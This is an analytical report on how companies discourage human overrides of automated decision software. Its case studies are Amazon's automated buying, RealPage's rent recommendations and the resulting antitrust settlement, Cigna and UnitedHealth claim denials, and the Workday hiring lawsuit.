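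## Prices and orders: Amazon's buyers and RealPage's landlords

A company can let its employees override software but make it so awkward that they rarely do. Two well-documented examples involve ordinary commercial decisions. At Amazon, retail managers gradually lost control over what the company ordered and what it paid. The US government accused the software company RealPage of pushing landlords to accept the rents it recommended.

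### How Amazon automated its buying

Besides hosting other merchants, Amazon buys goods from manufacturers and resells them. Vendor managers used to run this part of the business. TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an extract from Alex Kantrowitz's book *Always Day One*, describes one who worked with the detergent brand Tide. This manager worked out how much detergent each warehouse needed, when it had to arrive and what Amazon would pay per unit, then negotiated the price and placed the order. Amazon lost sales if the manager ordered too little and had to hold a clearance sale if there was too much.

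In 2012 Amazon's senior leaders began to ask whether people needed to do this work. Ralf Herbrich, who joined that November as director of machine learning, took on the effort to automate it, called Project Yoda internally. Textbook forecasting methods worked for products that sold in large volumes but failed for those that sold only occasionally. Herbrich recalled that they worked for perhaps 100 or 1,000 products, but Amazon had 20 million. His team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with what Amazon's employees had achieved.

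Once the forecasts were good enough, Amazon displayed them in the software that vendor managers already used. At that stage the forecasts were only advice, and managers still chose how much to order.

In 2015 the project became "Hands off the Wheel", and the software began placing orders unless somebody intervened. This moved the project from the first of the four steps of delegation to the third, where AI acts and a person can stop it. The programme eventually covered forecasting, pricing, purchasing and inventory planning, and parts of marketing and negotiation. For instance, suppliers used to call their vendor manager to get a place in Amazon's short "lightning deals" sales. From about 2016 they entered an offer in an online portal, which determined whether Amazon would take the deal and how many units it would buy.

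Amazon has continued in this direction. Fairwork (2025), a research project on working conditions, describes Amazon's Supply Chain Optimization Technology, a collection of systems that decide what inventory to buy, where to store it, and how to pick and ship it.

### How overriding became harder

At first, vendor managers could easily override the software. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago* (2018), a Bloomberg report based largely on accounts from current and former employees, describes a typical case. A brand would tell Amazon about a coming advertising campaign, and the manager would raise the order to meet demand that the algorithm did not expect because it lacked that information.

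As the forecasts improved, Amazon increasingly discouraged such changes. Anyone who overrode the software had to justify it, and the general push to automate made managers reluctant to try. Kantrowitz writes that senior leaders also set high targets for the percentage of retail employees' actions that should be entirely "hands off the wheel", and that some manual interventions needed approval from a category manager, a much more senior executive.

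Having to give a reason may improve decisions, since a manager who knows about an advertising campaign can easily explain it, while one acting on a hunch may reconsider. But a target for hands-off actions discourages good and bad overrides alike, because it counts both as failures to automate. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the target leaves the manager's power and knowledge intact but interferes with her intentions, because it gives her a reason to leave a doubtful order alone.

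Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, told Kantrowitz that managers could no longer order as freely as they used to, even when preparing for a big holiday. But she told Bloomberg that "the numbers don't lie" and said of the software that "it's a better model". Other employees were glad to be rid of inventory spreadsheets.

Fewer overrides at Amazon therefore do not prove that oversight got worse, and neither account records how many overrides there were or how they turned out. Both rely heavily on former employees. Still, the accounts agree on the main point, that managers could change orders but Amazon made it steadily harder to do so.

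### What became of the managers

Most of the vendor managers whom Kantrowitz traced did not lose their jobs. In a second extract from the book, TheWrap reports that many became product or program managers, who develop new products and services inside Amazon. A former vendor manager, who asked Kantrowitz not to use his real name, said that one retail category had shrunk from 12 people to three in two years, and that almost everyone he knew in retail had moved into one of these roles. Others left to advise brands on selling through Amazon, and Kwon founded a company that does this.

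Amazon (2020) endorsed the description of the programme as a way to reassign people rather than eliminate their jobs. The company made a rare round of layoffs in 2018, and according to Fortune (2026) it cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025, mostly middle managers, and another 16,000 in January 2026. The later cuts came a decade after "Hands off the Wheel" began and were part of a wider reduction in management layers, so they are poor evidence of how the programme affected Amazon's buyers. At least in the programme's early years, buyers mainly lost the authority to make decisions, not their jobs.

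The managers who stayed in retail became, in Kantrowitz's phrase, "more auditors than doers". They stopped choosing quantities and began looking for faults in the data behind the forecasts. Herbrich gives white socks as an example. The system kept forecasting demand for them badly, although few products should be easier to predict. A review found that Amazon's catalogue contained 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings or variant spellings. The forecasts recovered once the team standardised them.

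Gaube and colleagues would call this systemic oversight. A cleaned-up list of colours improves every later forecast that depends on it, but it doesn't help predict the effect of next week's advertising campaign, which happens only once and so leaves no pattern to find.

Managers also became responsible for far more products. Herbrich said that a vendor manager had once handled a few hundred and now handled between 10,000 and 100,000, though an Amazon spokesperson said he meant these numbers only as an example. Even with 10,000 products, a manager who spent a 40-hour week checking orders would have about 14 seconds for each. At that scale, managers depend on an alarm or report to find the products that need an override.

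### How RealPage's software recommended a rent

Amazon was automating its own purchases, so a bad order cost Amazon money. RealPage sells software that helps landlords set rents, and tenants pay those rents. Its two main pricing products are called AI Revenue Management and YieldStar. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a court filing that explains the government's settlement with RealPage, describes how they worked. A third product relied on data that landlords typed in themselves.

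Suppose a property manager had to set rents for the apartments coming vacant in a building with forty two-bedroom units, all with the same floor plan. RealPage's software first collected data from the programs landlords used to run their buildings, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers, and current and projected occupancy. The data came from competing landlords as well as the manager's own building, and much of it was not public.

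The software then estimated supply and demand. In AI Revenue Management, one model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment at the property. Two others predicted how likely existing tenants were to renew, one before the landlord had approved a renewal rent and the other afterwards. The software also used the landlord's target for the number of apartments of each floor plan to let by the end of the leasing period. Changing that target could directly change the recommended rent. If a building had little history of its own, the software could use data from another property.

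Rules called "guardrails" could then override the result. Competitors' data determined a lower and an upper limit for the rent. According to the government's complaint, the software never recommended a rent below the lower limit (a "hard floor") but could go above the upper one (a "soft ceiling"). Another rule raised the recommended rent once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy. The manager then saw a recommended rent for the two-bedroom floor plan, and the software also priced the individual apartments.

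She could accept or decline the recommendation, but the amended complaint, published in the Federal Register (2025), alleges that RealPage made accepting easy and declining harder and slower. In the data-labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, this kind of extra effort discouraged people from making corrections.

### Auto-accept and the pricing advisers

A setting called "auto-accept" let recommended rents take effect without anyone approving each one. The landlord's settings determined when this happened. At Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, the standard settings included daily and weekly limits and the days of the week on which auto-accept applied. Landlords exercised control in advance by setting such limits, and on an ordinary day no employee had to look at a rent that fell within them.

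The complaint alleges that RealPage pushed its clients to adopt auto-accept, and that Greystar's director of revenue management gave Greystar's settings to a counterpart at Willow Bridge, a rival landlord, who had asked for them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, executives from Willow Bridge and LivCor, another competitor, also took part in a RealPage user group that discussed how often landlords accepted the recommendations.

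Landlords who kept human approval still had to deal with RealPage's pricing advisers, employees who consult on how to configure the software and manage rental income. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced its original complaint in 2024, it accused the advisers of monitoring whether landlords complied with the recommendations. The complaint also alleges that they acted as a "check and balance" on property managers to increase acceptance. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) summarises this as an allegation that the advisers impeded landlords' employees who tried to reject a recommendation. Landlords that preferred to use their own advisers had to send them on a certification course lasting several days.

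In the example above, the property manager might decline the recommended rent of 2,100 dollars because building work next door is putting off visitors. If the allegations are right, refusing takes her longer than accepting, and she may have to defend her decision to an adviser whose employer made the recommendation. She still has the authority to charge less, but she may not use it on a busy day for one floor plan among several.

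### Were landlords free to refuse?

RealPage has said that its software only makes recommendations, which landlords were always free to refuse. This is probably true formally, since the software has a button for declining them. But the word "landlord" covers both the company that owns or manages the buildings and the employee who prices the apartments. A company may freely choose to buy the software, turn on auto-accept and welcome the advisers because it wants to limit its property managers' discretion. The phrase "check and balance" on property managers fits that reading. RealPage's defence may then be misleading about the employee, even if it is accurate about the company.

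A low acceptance rate would only partly support RealPage. A property manager might plan to charge $1,950, see a recommendation of $2,100 and settle on $2,080. If only exact matches count as acceptances, this would be a refusal, even though the software had moved the rent by $130. A high acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret. Landlords may accept most recommendations because they are profitable, and auto-accept can accept any number of them without anyone considering the rent.

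The government alleged that landlords had agreed to share sensitive information and to use software they knew would align their prices with competitors' prices. Its case didn't depend on landlords accepting every recommendation. Landlords who each refuse some recommendations can still end up charging higher rents if they all start from figures based on one another's private data.

The accusations covered a large part of the rental market. The six landlords whom the government added to the case in January 2025 operated more than 1.3 million apartments (Real Estate News, 2025). North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

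### What the settlement changed

The government and RealPage announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. Dixon (2026) reported a federal judge's approval on 19 May 2026 in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. The settlement did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing, and several of its terms protect landlords' ability to make their own decisions.

| What the government alleged | What the settlement requires |
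|---|---|
| RealPage made recommendations harder to decline than to accept | RealPage may not prohibit or impede a landlord from rejecting or overriding a recommended rent |
| RealPage pushed landlords to turn on auto-accept | Each landlord must set its own conditions for automatic acceptance |
| Pricing advisers worked to increase acceptance | RealPage may not require landlords to accept recommendations or give them incentives to do so |
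| The software had a hard floor and a soft ceiling | Rents may fall below the floor by the same percentage as they may exceed the ceiling, and the landlord sets that percentage |
| Recommendations drew on competitors' private data | RealPage may not use such data to calculate a rent, with narrow exceptions |

RealPage may still train its models on some private data, but only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases. Its pricing advisers may continue to work with landlords but may not pass on competitors' confidential information. Each year, RealPage must certify that the advisers have sworn they did not do so. A monitor chosen by the government will check compliance for three years, which may be extended by 18 months. The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

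The agreement is unusual in treating obstacles to overriding the software as a legal problem in themselves. But its purpose was to make landlords compete, not to ensure that a person considers each rent. Landlords can still legally use auto-accept for every apartment they own, as long as they choose the settings themselves. The ban on incentives applies to RealPage, so landlords can also reward their own property managers for following the software. Those managers could therefore face as much pressure from their employers as before, even with much less from RealPage.

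RealPage faced no financial penalty under its settlement with the Justice Department (Real Estate News, *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit*, 2025). Most of the money at stake is in a separate Tennessee class action by renters who accused dozens of corporate landlords of fixing prices through RealPage's software. The renters' lawyers, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), put the settlements at 359.9 million dollars before fees and other deductions. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right. Monterose (2026), in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*, reported final approval on 16 October. One legal expert told Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, that the case was not necessarily the final word on pricing by algorithm.

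Greystar settled separately with several states for $7 million, and Willow Bridge reached its own agreement with the authorities in July 2026. North Carolina's case against RealPage was still active when the judge approved the federal settlement in May.

Landlords who used the software evidently still had to answer for their rents. RealPage says in its defence that landlords were free to refuse the recommended rents. That makes it harder for a landlord to blame the software, because a company that could have charged less is responsible for not doing so. The property managers who had to work through the screens and deal with the advisers had much less influence over how the system operated.

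### Do overrides improve decisions?

Discouraging overrides does harm only if some of them are good. Amazon is now arguing about this with its warehouse managers, over software that recommends how many workers each area needs and when to move people between areas. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, relaying a Business Insider investigation from July 2026, reports that some managers asked engineers to switch the system off. They complained that it withdrew workers after brief dips in the flow of packages, just before the work picked up again, and that it didn't account for what individual workers could physically do.

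Amazon's planners saw the overrides as the problem. According to an internal document cited in IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same investigation, manual changes and old habits weaken even the best models. Amazon began tracking such changes more closely, and another planning document set "hard enforcement" as "the end goal for 2026", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026). Amazon says the premise of the reporting is incorrect. It says it is testing the tools at a small number of American sites and that managers still make the final staffing decisions. It also says the documents date from an early phase and don't describe how the system works now.

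Good judgement was only part of what the managers were defending. According to the internal documents, some sites kept more staff than they needed, and some altered time records by hand to hide hours. A manager judged on the output of one area has a reason to keep workers there even when another area needs them more.

The documents also contain a more serious argument, that Amazon cannot measure an algorithm's accuracy unless managers follow it. This has some merit, because if a manager keeps ten workers when the software recommended seven, nobody finds out whether seven would have been enough. But Amazon could test the software without enforcing every recommendation if it followed the software on some randomly chosen shifts and let managers decide on others.

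Kesavan and Kushwaha, two business-school researchers, ran an experiment of this general kind with a retailer of car spare parts whose merchants used a data-driven tool. Their *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) examined how profit changed when merchants could override the tool's decisions. Companies usually allow overrides because an employee may know something that the data do not show. On average, the merchants' overrides reduced profit, but they increased it for products in their growth stage.

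That exception makes sense if overrides help when a person has information that the tool lacks. When a part has sold steadily for years, software can forecast from a long sales record, and a merchant who changes the order is probably making it less accurate. When a part's sales are still growing, its short record understates future demand, but a merchant may have heard from garages that they are starting to need it. Amazon's vendor managers also had information the software lacked when a brand told them about an advertising campaign. A firm that discourages all overrides equally would gain on products with steady sales and lose on those with growing sales.

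Results from one spare-parts retailer may not apply to other businesses, and managers' discretion can fail in other ways. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024), which studied a pharmacy chain that let store managers set prices, warns that behavioural biases can lead managers to make poor decisions despite their knowledge of local conditions. At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, algorithms price most products while managers watch and can intervene. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments there to measure the commercial effect of those interventions, so a company can measure the value of its overseers instead of assuming it.

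Average profit also gives little weight to rare disasters. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe two failures of automatic pricing. In one, algorithms that tracked competitors' prices produced a textbook listed at 23 million dollars. In the other, thousands of products went on sale for a penny, and some small sellers lost up to 100,000 pounds. A person with no special knowledge of the market could have spotted either mistake. An employee who makes slightly worse decisions than the software on most days may still be worth having if she catches one such error, provided she still checks the software's decisions and her employer has not taught her to leave them alone.

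Profit is the wrong measure for some of the people these decisions affect. A property manager who overrides a recommended rent because it seems too high may cost her employer money and save a tenant from having to move. That would count as a bad override by the standard of the spare-parts experiment. The same problem arises when managers overrule hiring tests and when health insurers hold staff to targets based on a prediction, because the applicant or patient bears much of the harm from a mistake.

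## Health-insurance denials: Cigna and UnitedHealth

In many American states, a health insurer that wants to refuse a claim on medical grounds must first have one of its doctors review it, but the law cannot easily ensure that the doctor does more than sign the refusal. Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the country's largest insurers, both say that their clinicians make the decisions, but former employees, patients and senators say that software largely made them.

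### How PxDx matched claims to diagnoses

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain in 2021, and his physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test confirmed it. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter carried the signature of a medical director, one of the doctors Cigna employs to review claims. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that the same medical director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

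She was using a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Cigna had drawn up a list of tests and procedures, with the illnesses for which it would accept each one. The software compared the treatment in each claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the two did not match, it marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director, who signed off on such claims in batches. Former employees said the doctors did this without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, putting the pace at 50 claims in ten seconds.

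According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody outside Cigna knows how many claims PxDx checked and approved, so these figures don't give a denial rate.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to elaborate. Cigna pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so a denial leaves the patient with a bill but does not withhold care.

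Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, found the first of these explanations implausible because Cigna had been paying such claims before it had the system. A 2014 company presentation supports him. Cigna was then paying for every autonomic nervous system test without looking at the patient's file. The company estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously covered, and it added the test.

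### How long a doctor could have looked

The 1.2-second average is Cigna's own figure, but a simple calculation gives an upper limit on review time without relying on it:

Time per claim = (reviewers × hours each) ÷ claims

ProPublica obtained the totals for three medical directors in January and February 2022. If each director worked 40 eight-hour days in those two months and handled only PxDx cases, each would have had 320 hours, or 1,152,000 seconds, to review them.

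| Medical director | PxDx denials in two months | Most time available per claim |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor who denied van Terheyden's claim | 121,000 | 9.5 seconds |
| A second doctor | More than 80,000 | 14.4 seconds |
| A third doctor | More than 63,000 | 18.3 seconds |
| All three together | About 264,000 | 13.1 seconds |

The true times per case must have been shorter if the doctors had any other work. At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one doctor's time. Former Cigna doctors said the totals counted only denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the figures. Even if some of the cases were approvals, the doctors would have had no more time for each.

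If a doctor needs five minutes to open a file and read the relevant notes, a real review of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for 78 doctors over the two months.

Cigna had little financial reason to employ people to review such small claims. Former executives said that the usual process, in which a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Cigna expected to save roughly $2.4 million a year by denying claims for the nerve test, or about $135 per denial. At $200 per review, properly checking those 17,800 claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the expected savings.

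Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team created the list, defended the system as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny, including claims for unneeded or harmful care. His argument has some merit, because if the list is medically sound, a doctor who checks fifty identical mismatches adds little and might better spend her time checking the list itself. Checking the list would be the systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe. But a list cannot allow for circumstances its creators did not foresee, and the former Cigna doctors said that claims marked for denial lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

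Another Cigna doctor reviewed van Terheyden's claim and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent doctor overruled Cigna seven months after the blood test, and the company paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 claims with no further review.

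Some Cigna executives had wondered whether such quick denials were lawful, and a former official said the legal department approved the idea. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have trouble complying with state law, which requires them to be objective and flexible. The Hospitalist reported that two Cigna plan members sued in California, alleging that the company had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In May 2025, a Georgetown Law litigation tracker listed the case as still in briefing.

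### How nH Predict estimated a patient's stay

UnitedHealth's software affects whether patients receive care at all. The dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who qualify for Medicare, the federal health programme for Americans aged 65 and over. The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member. The insurers must cover whatever traditional Medicare covers, but they may require prior authorisation, which is approval of a treatment before the patient receives it.

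Care after a hospital stay is an obvious place for insurers to save money. In 2022, traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and physiotherapy, and about $1,907 for 30 days of nursing visits at home. These figures come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The report drew on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS.

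A company called naviHealth manages this kind of care for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group bought it in 2020, and UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, began moving its Medicare Advantage members' care to naviHealth the following year. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, uses the experience of similar patients to estimate how much care a patient will need. The Subcommittee describes one patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on 3 June 2019, for whom the algorithm appears to have projected 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further coverage on the 17th day.

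Such an estimate is useful for planning, but some patients will always need longer stays than similar patients. A stroke patient who also catches pneumonia, for example, may recover much more slowly than the average stroke patient. If the insurer stops paying when the estimated stay ends, it is treating a typical stay as the maximum. The patient in the Senate report is a single case from before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and the timing could be a coincidence.

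Staff targets would make human review less likely to be an independent check on the algorithm. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that UnitedHealthcare set its reviewers performance goals that included strictly following the algorithm's recommendations. The Subcommittee cites these reports but reproduces no document setting such a goal. Under such a goal, as with Amazon's "hands off the wheel" targets, an employee who thought a patient needed 25 days instead of 17 would damage her own record each time she said so. Automation bias could lead reviewers to follow the estimate even without a target.

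UnitedHealthcare says that nH Predict did not decide who was admitted to nursing facilities. An internal presentation from January 2022 described a naviHealth employee using nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement for a patient still in hospital. The company told the Subcommittee that any suggestion in the document that the algorithm made such decisions was an error. Like Humana and CVS, it said that only human reviewers could issue final denials on medical grounds. These statements could all be true even if reviewers almost always followed the algorithm.

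### What the Senate investigators found

UnitedHealthcare denied 8.7% of requests for care in post-hospital facilities in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, according to the Subcommittee's data. Its denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so the totals that insurers must report did not show the increase.

| Insurer | Skilled nursing denials, 2019 | Skilled nursing denials, 2022 | Inpatient rehabilitation denials, 2019 | Inpatient rehabilitation denials, 2022 |
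|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 12.6% | 43.6% | 71.4% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 6.3% | 55.4% | 51.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.7% | 39.3% | 48.1% |

UnitedHealthcare's annual denials for skilled nursing rose from about 3,000 to about 34,000. The steepest rise coincided with the move to naviHealth, which suggests a link, but the other two insurers' figures complicate that explanation. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and its denial rate for skilled nursing fell slightly. CVS had the highest rate of the three throughout. Insurers can evidently deny a lot of care with or without this algorithm. The Subcommittee did not claim to have shown that software caused the increase, and it called the figures troubling whether they resulted from predictive technology or human discretion.

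In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Internal committee minutes recorded that requests were handled faster and more were denied. The company attributed the additional denials to evidence against the requests that the original reviews had missed. The Subcommittee notes that clinicians still issued the denials but issued more of them when they used the technology. The software may have helped them notice valid grounds for denial, or it may have directed their attention to anything that could justify one. Independent doctors would have to re-examine the additional denials to find out which.

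At CVS, reviewers could see the software's recommendations, though the company said it did not direct them to read or rely on them. CVS also tested a model designed to maximise approvals and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests the company thought it should deny. An insurer that says its software can only approve requests still chooses how readily the software approves them and how many go to a reviewer who may refuse them.

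In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to end in an appeal. An email described the goal as "making the correct decision early in the process". The Subcommittee suspected that the company meant to correct only the denials that patients were likely to contest, rather than all wrongful denials. The emails are consistent with either reading, but they show that UnitedHealthcare knew it was losing many appeals over this kind of care.

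### Where the Lokken lawsuit stands

The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth Group in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to deny elderly patients care (quoted in Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*). In February 2025 the judge allowed claims for breach of contract to proceed, according to Clough's *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (2025). Federal Medicare law displaced several other claims, according to Midpage's summary of the proceedings, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025).

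The surviving claims depend on what UnitedHealth promised its members. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, explain that the plan documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions, and that the plaintiffs say using nH Predict was inconsistent with this. The plaintiffs do not need to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate. A member who paid for a clinician's judgement and received a software estimate with a clinician's name on it would have a complaint even if the estimate was good. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), filed in August, therefore measures part of the loss as the extra premium members paid for a review they did not get.

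In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. These records could show how often reviewers departed from the estimate and what happened to them when they did, neither of which is in the public evidence.

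No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true. In May 2026, the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026, the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on the government's role in setting premiums.

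### Why 90% is not the error rate of all denials

The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is based on the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. It would apply to all denials only if those that nobody appealed were wrong just as often.

The best data for testing the claim come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a June 2026 report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). It covers how 19 insurers handled requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. Among appealed denials issued by naviHealth, they reversed 97%. A reversal rate above 90% is therefore plausible, although these figures concern admissions, not decisions to end a stay early.

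Out of 1,000 such denials, patients would appeal 180, and the insurers would reverse 171 and uphold 9. Nobody would re-examine the other 820. The table counts every reversal as an error and shows how the error rate for all 1,000 depends on how many of those 820 were also wrong.

| Share of the 820 unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials per 1,000 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 17% |
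| 10% | 253 | 25% |
| 50% | 581 | 58% |
| 89% | 901 | 90% |
| All | 991 | 99% |

The appeals data are compatible with any error rate from 17% to 99%. For the rate to be 90%, about nine in ten of the denials that patients accepted would also have to be wrong. That is possible but unlikely if people with strong cases are the most inclined to appeal. But some people with strong cases don't appeal because they are too ill or have nobody to help them with the paperwork.

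A reversal rate is weaker evidence about denials overall when fewer of them are appealed. Rogin, reporting for PBS on health insurance more broadly, cited federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021. If insurers had reversed 90% of the denials that were appealed, they would have admitted to errors in fewer than two of every 1,000 denials, and about 998 would never have been appealed.

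A better method is to sample denials whether or not anyone appealed them. According to the Subcommittee, the inspector general did this for requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. This share is lower than the 17% minimum in the table because it covers an earlier year and all kinds of care. No comparable sample exists for nH Predict.

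Reversals are also an imperfect measure of error. A patient may win an appeal because her doctor supplied a record missing from the first request, in which case neither the software nor the reviewer made an error with the information available. Reversal rates vary by type of care and by insurer. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term acute care hospitals. For inpatient rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another.

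Even so, the insurers withdrew at least one in six of their skilled nursing denials, including nearly all of those that patients appealed. Their first reviews were therefore probably not effective oversight.

### What regulators did next

Medicare's regulators issued rules in 2023 that took effect in January 2024. Under these rules, a Medicare Advantage insurer may use its own criteria only where traditional Medicare's are not fully established. It may refuse care in a particular kind of facility only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting. The regulators addressed algorithms directly in a February 2024 memo, writing that AI could "assist" in predicting how long a patient would stay, but that insurers must base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances.

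The Subcommittee objected that the memo did not say how an insurer should stop the prediction from influencing the reviewer. It recommended that insurers disclose how they use predictive tools and adopt rules to protect reviewers from undue influence. An inspector can check that a clinician signed a denial and that the file mentions the patient's condition, but would need records of overrides and staff targets to know whether the clinician was free to disagree.

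California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care on medical grounds. That rule alone would not stop a licensed doctor from signing fifty denials in ten seconds, the problem that PxDx exposed. The law also requires decisions to reflect the individual patient's circumstances, and its effect will depend on whether the state enforces that requirement.

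Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorisation, but KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* notes that a new pilot is testing AI tools to conduct it for a limited set of services. When Medicare announced the pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), in 2025, it planned to pay technology companies a share of the spending they averted and to have clinicians make the final denials. The companies employing those clinicians would therefore have a financial interest in refusals, much as Medicare Advantage insurers do.

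There is little evidence on whether the rules have worked. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley argued that the problem had, if anything, got worse. The company's denial rate for skilled nursing rose from 12.6% in 2022 to 12.9% in June 2024. According to the letter, the increase amounts to thousands of extra denials a year, but at the 2022 number of requests it would be about 800. Over the same period, its denial rate for inpatient rehabilitation fell from 71.4% to 66%, though 16 smaller insurers averaged 41%. These figures compare one month with a full year, and suggest that little had changed five months after the Medicare rules took effect. They are too early to show any effect of California's law or WISeR.

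The inspector general recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on each request, including the type of care and the contractor that handled it. Medicare's regulators neither accepted nor rejected the report's three further recommendations, one of which was to fix the problems in first reviews that lead to so many reversals. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many people review these requests and how many of them are doctors. Those numbers would make it possible to calculate review time the same way as for Cigna. The senators also asked whether company policy still bars AI from making a final denial.

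## Hiring: Workday's screening software and tests of human reviewers

Patients can make an insurer review a denial by appealing it, but rejected job applicants may receive only a short email or no reply, and they usually cannot tell whether anybody read their applications. Fewer than one in ten respondents to the Rutgers-led survey would let AI make the final choice in hiring. Applicants suing the software company Workday say its tools are already rejecting people. Tests of whether human reviewers improve hiring decisions have had mixed results.

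### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, lost his job in information technology around 2017. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he sent more than 100 applications to companies that used Workday's hiring system, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, which convinced him that software was making the decisions. He sued Workday in a federal court in California in February 2023.

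Mobley relies on disparate impact, the legal theory that a hiring practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, the plaintiffs say that Workday's tools draw on historical hiring data and apply the same screening logic at many employers. They also object to "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment history, which could count against people who have been ill.

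Mobley is suing Workday, not the employers that turned him down. He does not claim that Workday would have employed him (Law and the Workplace, 2025). He argues that it acted as the employers' agent, meaning that it carried out part of their business on their behalf. On his argument, an employer that lets Workday's software reject applicants has delegated part of its hiring to Workday, so Workday should be liable for discrimination in that part as the employer would be.

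In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin found this theory plausible enough for the case to continue. She ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could count as an employer in the case, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would break the law, so Lin did not rule on what the software had done.

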